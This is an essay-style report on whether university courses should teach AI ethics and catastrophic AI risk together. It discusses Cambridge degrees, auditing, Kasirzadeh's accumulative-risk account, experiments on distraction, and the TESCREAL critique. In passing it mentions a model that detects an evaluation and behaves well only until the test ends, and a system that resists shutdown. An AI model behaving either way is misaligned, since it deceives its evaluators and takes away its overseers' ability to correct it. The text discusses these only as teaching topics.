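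Another graduate of the MPhil works at the same institute as an AI Risk Advisor, according to the Algorithmic Majorities Project's *Meet Our Team*. She and the rest of the project's team met on the degree. The two graduates' careers suggest that a degree in AI ethics does not shut people out of work on advanced AI, but it is unclear how often graduates take this route because CFI does not seem to publish figures on where they go.

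Others continue in research. Mathilda Mulert, who took the MPhil in 2024–25, told the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that the freedom to choose her own topics had made her want to do a PhD. The centre's students can apply for its doctorate in AI and Society or for one in another department, but the University of Cambridge doesn't admit them automatically.

Many MSt students already have jobs and may use the degree in them. The University of Cambridge plans for about 65 students in each cohort, many from technology companies and others from finance, health, education and the public sector. Some want to move into ethics or policy. Siobhan, a student profiled by the university, joined after a career in energy and became interested in how AI affects young people's lives.

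CSER's MPhil is only in its second year, so it is too early to judge. CSER does not seem to have published any information on its graduates' jobs. According to the University of Cambridge, students who want to continue can apply for a doctorate in a relevant faculty.

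## Arguments for and against one shared syllabus

Most calls to bring AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk closer together are about research or regulation, so they need some adapting to apply to teaching. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) proposed a truce between "presentists" and "futurists". In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split between the two camps a mistake. ÓhÉigeartaigh was executive director of CSER at the time, and Cave later taught one of the first electives on CFI's MPhil, but Cambridge has still put the two subjects in separate degrees.

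### Shared methods

A shared syllabus makes most sense if students of both subjects need the same skills, and auditing is a good candidate. Someone who checks hiring software for bias and someone who checks a model for dangerous abilities both have to decide what to measure, get access to the system and persuade a company to act on the result. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, mention audits as one of the few areas where even hostile critics might cooperate with people who worry about extinction, though they think the chance may be slim.

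Methods can also pass from one field to the other. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the example of interpretability. Researchers studying social risks wanted models whose decisions people could understand, and researchers studying existential risk now try to work out what happens inside much larger models. According to *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, people who study present harms could learn from the other field's forecasting and contingency planning.

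The two fields may overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. An auditor checking hiring software for bias can compare its decisions with what later happened to the applicants. An auditor looking for deception has to allow for a model that detects the test and behaves well until it is over, which is not normally a problem with hiring software. Students could take the same class on what an audit is, but they would soon need different training.

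A joint course does save time on the technical introduction. Two separate courses would each have to explain how developers train a model.

### From present harms to catastrophe

If present harms can cause or worsen a catastrophe, a course on catastrophe should cover them. Kasirzadeh argues in detail that they can. In the usual "decisive" account, a single superintelligent system causes the disaster. In her "accumulative" account, many ordinary systems each disrupt part of society, such as the labour market or elections. The disruptions spread and make one another worse, and societies gradually lose their ability to recover. Eventually a shock they could once have survived causes a collapse they can't reverse.

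She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, people censor themselves because they expect to be watched, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

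Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and notes how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But most societies recovered from the pandemic, so it is better evidence that damage spreads than that it would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks the complexity makes her account more realistic, and she calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. Until those exist, her hypothesis will be hard to test.

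*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that today's AI can worsen existential risks from other sources. For example, AI-generated falsehoods could discourage people from getting vaccinated during an engineered pandemic. This claim is easier to accept because it doesn't require AI to cause the collapse by itself.

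Either claim would justify teaching disinformation, surveillance and job losses in a course on catastrophe. The case for including biased decisions is weaker. Discrimination appears in Kasirzadeh's story as part of a general loss of rights, but the central event is a cyberattack, and she accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. An ethics teacher might also dislike this reason for including bias. A court that jails someone because of a biased score has done a serious wrong even if civilisation survives, and students could miss that if the course presents the jailing mainly as a step towards collapse.

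### Graduates who will regulate both

Graduates who work in government may have to deal with both kinds of risk in the same law. An article in Lawfare argues that serious AI harms, current or potential, call for oversight at every major stage, from design and training to deployment and later fine-tuning. Many rules against present harms would also be first steps towards regulating more advanced systems. An official drafting a rule on outside auditors' access to models, for instance, should know what auditors need to see to assess each kind of risk.

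Sætra and Danaher point out that risk managers routinely handle very different risks together. In their example, a chemical company has to prevent spills now and plan for a future in which its carbon-intensive business is no longer viable. The company can tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, and its effort should be in proportion to the danger.

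This argument applies only to students who will have such jobs. A hospital manager who buys diagnostic software needs to know a lot about bias and very little about loss of control. A large regulator can hire specialists in each. The argument is therefore a better case for a shared course on governance, like Stanford's, than for a core module that every student in an institute must take.

Specialists still have to talk to one another, and the usual vocabulary makes that harder. As *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) points out, calling bias a "near-term" problem suggests that the people who study it are short-sighted. Using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that discrimination doesn't endanger anyone. A joint class could teach students to avoid both mistakes.

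### What breadth costs

CFI's core module lasts 12 hours. If its teachers gave half of that to catastrophic risk, they would have six hours left for the history of AI, bias, power, machine ethics and all other topics. A single 90-minute session would take an eighth of the module, which is much easier to justify but allows time for little more than an introduction.

A joint syllabus is also more work to maintain. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) warns that AI and its regulation change faster than universities usually revise their teaching. A teacher who assigns both literatures must keep two sets of readings up to date, and probably knows one of them much better.

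Teachers can limit the drawbacks of a shared syllabus by choosing topics that belong to both fields, such as whose values a model should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that researchers concentrate on such problems, an approach they call "critical bridging". But students would still need separate time for the conflicting definitions of fairness and for the reasons a system might resist shutdown.

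Teachers could also spread both subjects through existing classes. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) claims that standalone ethics modules "demonstrably underperform" because students don't apply them to technical decisions, and proposes teaching ethics throughout an engineering degree. This claim gives reason to doubt that a single week on bias would help engineering students much. It is weaker evidence about teaching catastrophic risk, or about students of philosophy and law, whose classes may involve no technical decisions.

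### Different kinds of evidence

Students with a shared reading list have to judge court records, laboratory tests and arguments about machines that don't exist yet. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) suggest that a central cause of the division between near-term and long-term work is a tension between two good reasons for choosing a problem, that people understand it well or that it could be extremely bad. They recommend replacing the two labels with questions about how advanced the AI is and how distant, certain and extreme its effects are.

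These questions raise topics that two separate courses might each leave to the other. For example, today's systems could change people's expectations of privacy for generations.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe a dispute that would work well in a seminar. In 2016, Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligent AI was not a threat, because few of them expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the disagreement was more about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet. Students who read only one side might miss that the two sides were answering different questions.

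Even "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh lists four: a bad event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. In the last sense, if a model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and each mistake costs $500,000 on average, the risk is $5,000 per consultation, but nobody has comparable data on human extinction.

Sætra and Danaher would put both kinds of risk on one chart of likelihood and impact. They tentatively place extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They acknowledge that some AI ethics researchers regard the choice of which risks to chart as political and want to discuss who benefits from it. A teacher who uses the chart should let students argue about the chart itself as well as where each risk belongs on it.

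Students from the two fields may also have different norms for classroom discussion. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, people from the alignment community went to ethics conferences and asked researchers directly why they dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI. The questioners may have thought this was normal, but the researchers felt interrogated. A seminar leader can deal with such friction. Different standards of evidence are not a good enough reason to keep students apart either, since universities teach economic history even though historians and economists disagree about evidence.

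### The crowding-out experiments

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this argument into two premises, that such talk increases hype and investment, among other effects, and that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. Both premises are open to question. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry about extinction. More investment also need not stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

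Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a simpler claim, that reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the website Prolific, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk from AI, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

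The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| What people rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
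| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large change, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck.

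Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what a distraction effect would produce, though only the first is statistically clear. The one decrease was in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers, but they don't rule out a small one.

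*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

### Why a timetable is different

People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a course has a fixed number of sessions, so more time on one topic leaves less for the others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about institutions. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also leave open what happens to teaching time.

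Adding sessions on catastrophic risk may reduce the time spent on present harms, depending on which sessions the teacher removes. In a course with six sessions on present harms and four on other subjects, replacing two of the six would cut teaching on present harms by a third, while replacing two of the other four would leave it unchanged.

Students also differ from the people in the experiments. They choose their course, spend weeks on it and have to please a teacher who has her own views. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, whereas a course is supposed to produce knowledge. A student could remain very worried about biased decisions and never learn how to measure bias. A university could test this by running two versions of one course that differ only in those two sessions, assigning students at random and giving everyone the same exam on both subjects.

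Some critics think universities focus too much on catastrophic AI risk. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Washington Post* article headlined "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". Stanford's 2025 syllabuses don't suggest such a fixation, since even the governance course had more lectures on present harms than lectures explicitly about catastrophe. Student clubs and research funding could have a different emphasis.

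A general ethics course may give catastrophic risk too little time. A teacher who thinks the risk is a fantasy could assign one critical article in the last week, and students would then know the objections better than the argument. The same can happen to AI ethics in a safety course with one class on bias. A simple precaution is to assign work by each subject's specialists before work by their critics.

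### Critics who object to the combination itself

Some critics would reject a shared syllabus however the teacher divided the time. In 2024, Gebru and Torres argued that the ideas behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They group these ideologies under the name TESCREAL, an acronym that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in this movement, and that it uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability while its systems harm marginalised groups. They want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures.

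Someone who accepts this might say that a paper on superintelligence gains respectability it hasn't earned when it appears beside a study of biased software. Sætra and Danaher report a similar view from the linguist Emily Bender, who says that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. Eugenicists such as Francis Galton and Karl Pearson helped found modern statistics, which AI ethics researchers use to measure bias.

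The criticism about accountability is harder to dismiss. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* says that talk of existential risk can help technology companies recruit staff, attract investment and shape regulation in their favour, whether or not the risk is real. Some people in AI ethics would support closer cooperation if those working on catastrophic risk admitted this. A shared course could assign Gebru and Torres alongside Brennan so that students understand the dispute.

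### Two courses built to combine the subjects

*I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a 15-week course from autumn 2023 called "Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future". The course combined philosophy, AI safety and the social study of science and technology. Students of any subject could take it with no knowledge of AI, and most were probably undergraduates.

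The first three weeks introduced AI. Later weeks covered humanity's future, alignment, the singularity, consciousness, duties to future people and governance. Only one weekly title (7%), "From Intelligence to Superintelligence", is explicitly about catastrophic risk, and four others are on related topics. The readings cover catastrophe much more than the titles do. For example, students read an intellectual history of human extinction for a week called "What are the stakes?"

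The course leaves out most of AI ethics, with no week on bias, privacy or work. Of the 34 required readings and videos, a taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues treats present harms most clearly. Bostrom wrote four of the readings. The social study of technology is most visible in Sheila Jasanoff's chapter on risk and responsibility, so it has a much smaller share of the course than the teacher's description suggests.

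Readers who commented on the syllabus noticed some of this. One worried that nearly all the required reading came from people close to effective altruism, and that students might not be able to tell accepted facts from the teacher's opinions. Another suggested assigning critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun. A third wanted less on effective altruism and more on technical alignment, forecasting and governance. None of these three asked for a class on biased decisions.

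The Center for AI Safety's course "AI Safety, Ethics, and Society" covers all three subjects in its title. Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, advertised a free online edition that ran from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026 and took about five hours a week, or roughly 65 hours over 13 weeks. Participants who finished received a certificate, but the advertisement mentions no university credit, so a graduate student would probably have had to take the course on top of her degree.

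The course follows a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, who also advised the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. Edson's advertisement mentions military uses of AI, the global balance of power and threats to peace. It leaves out bias, privacy and accountability, although "Ethics" is in the course's name. This is only weak evidence that the course neglects them, because Edson was writing to political scientists and had good reason to stress international conflict. Relying on one textbook is a clearer limitation, because it gives students one person's account of both fields unless the teachers add other readings. Persily's students at Stanford, by contrast, read "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" for the same class.
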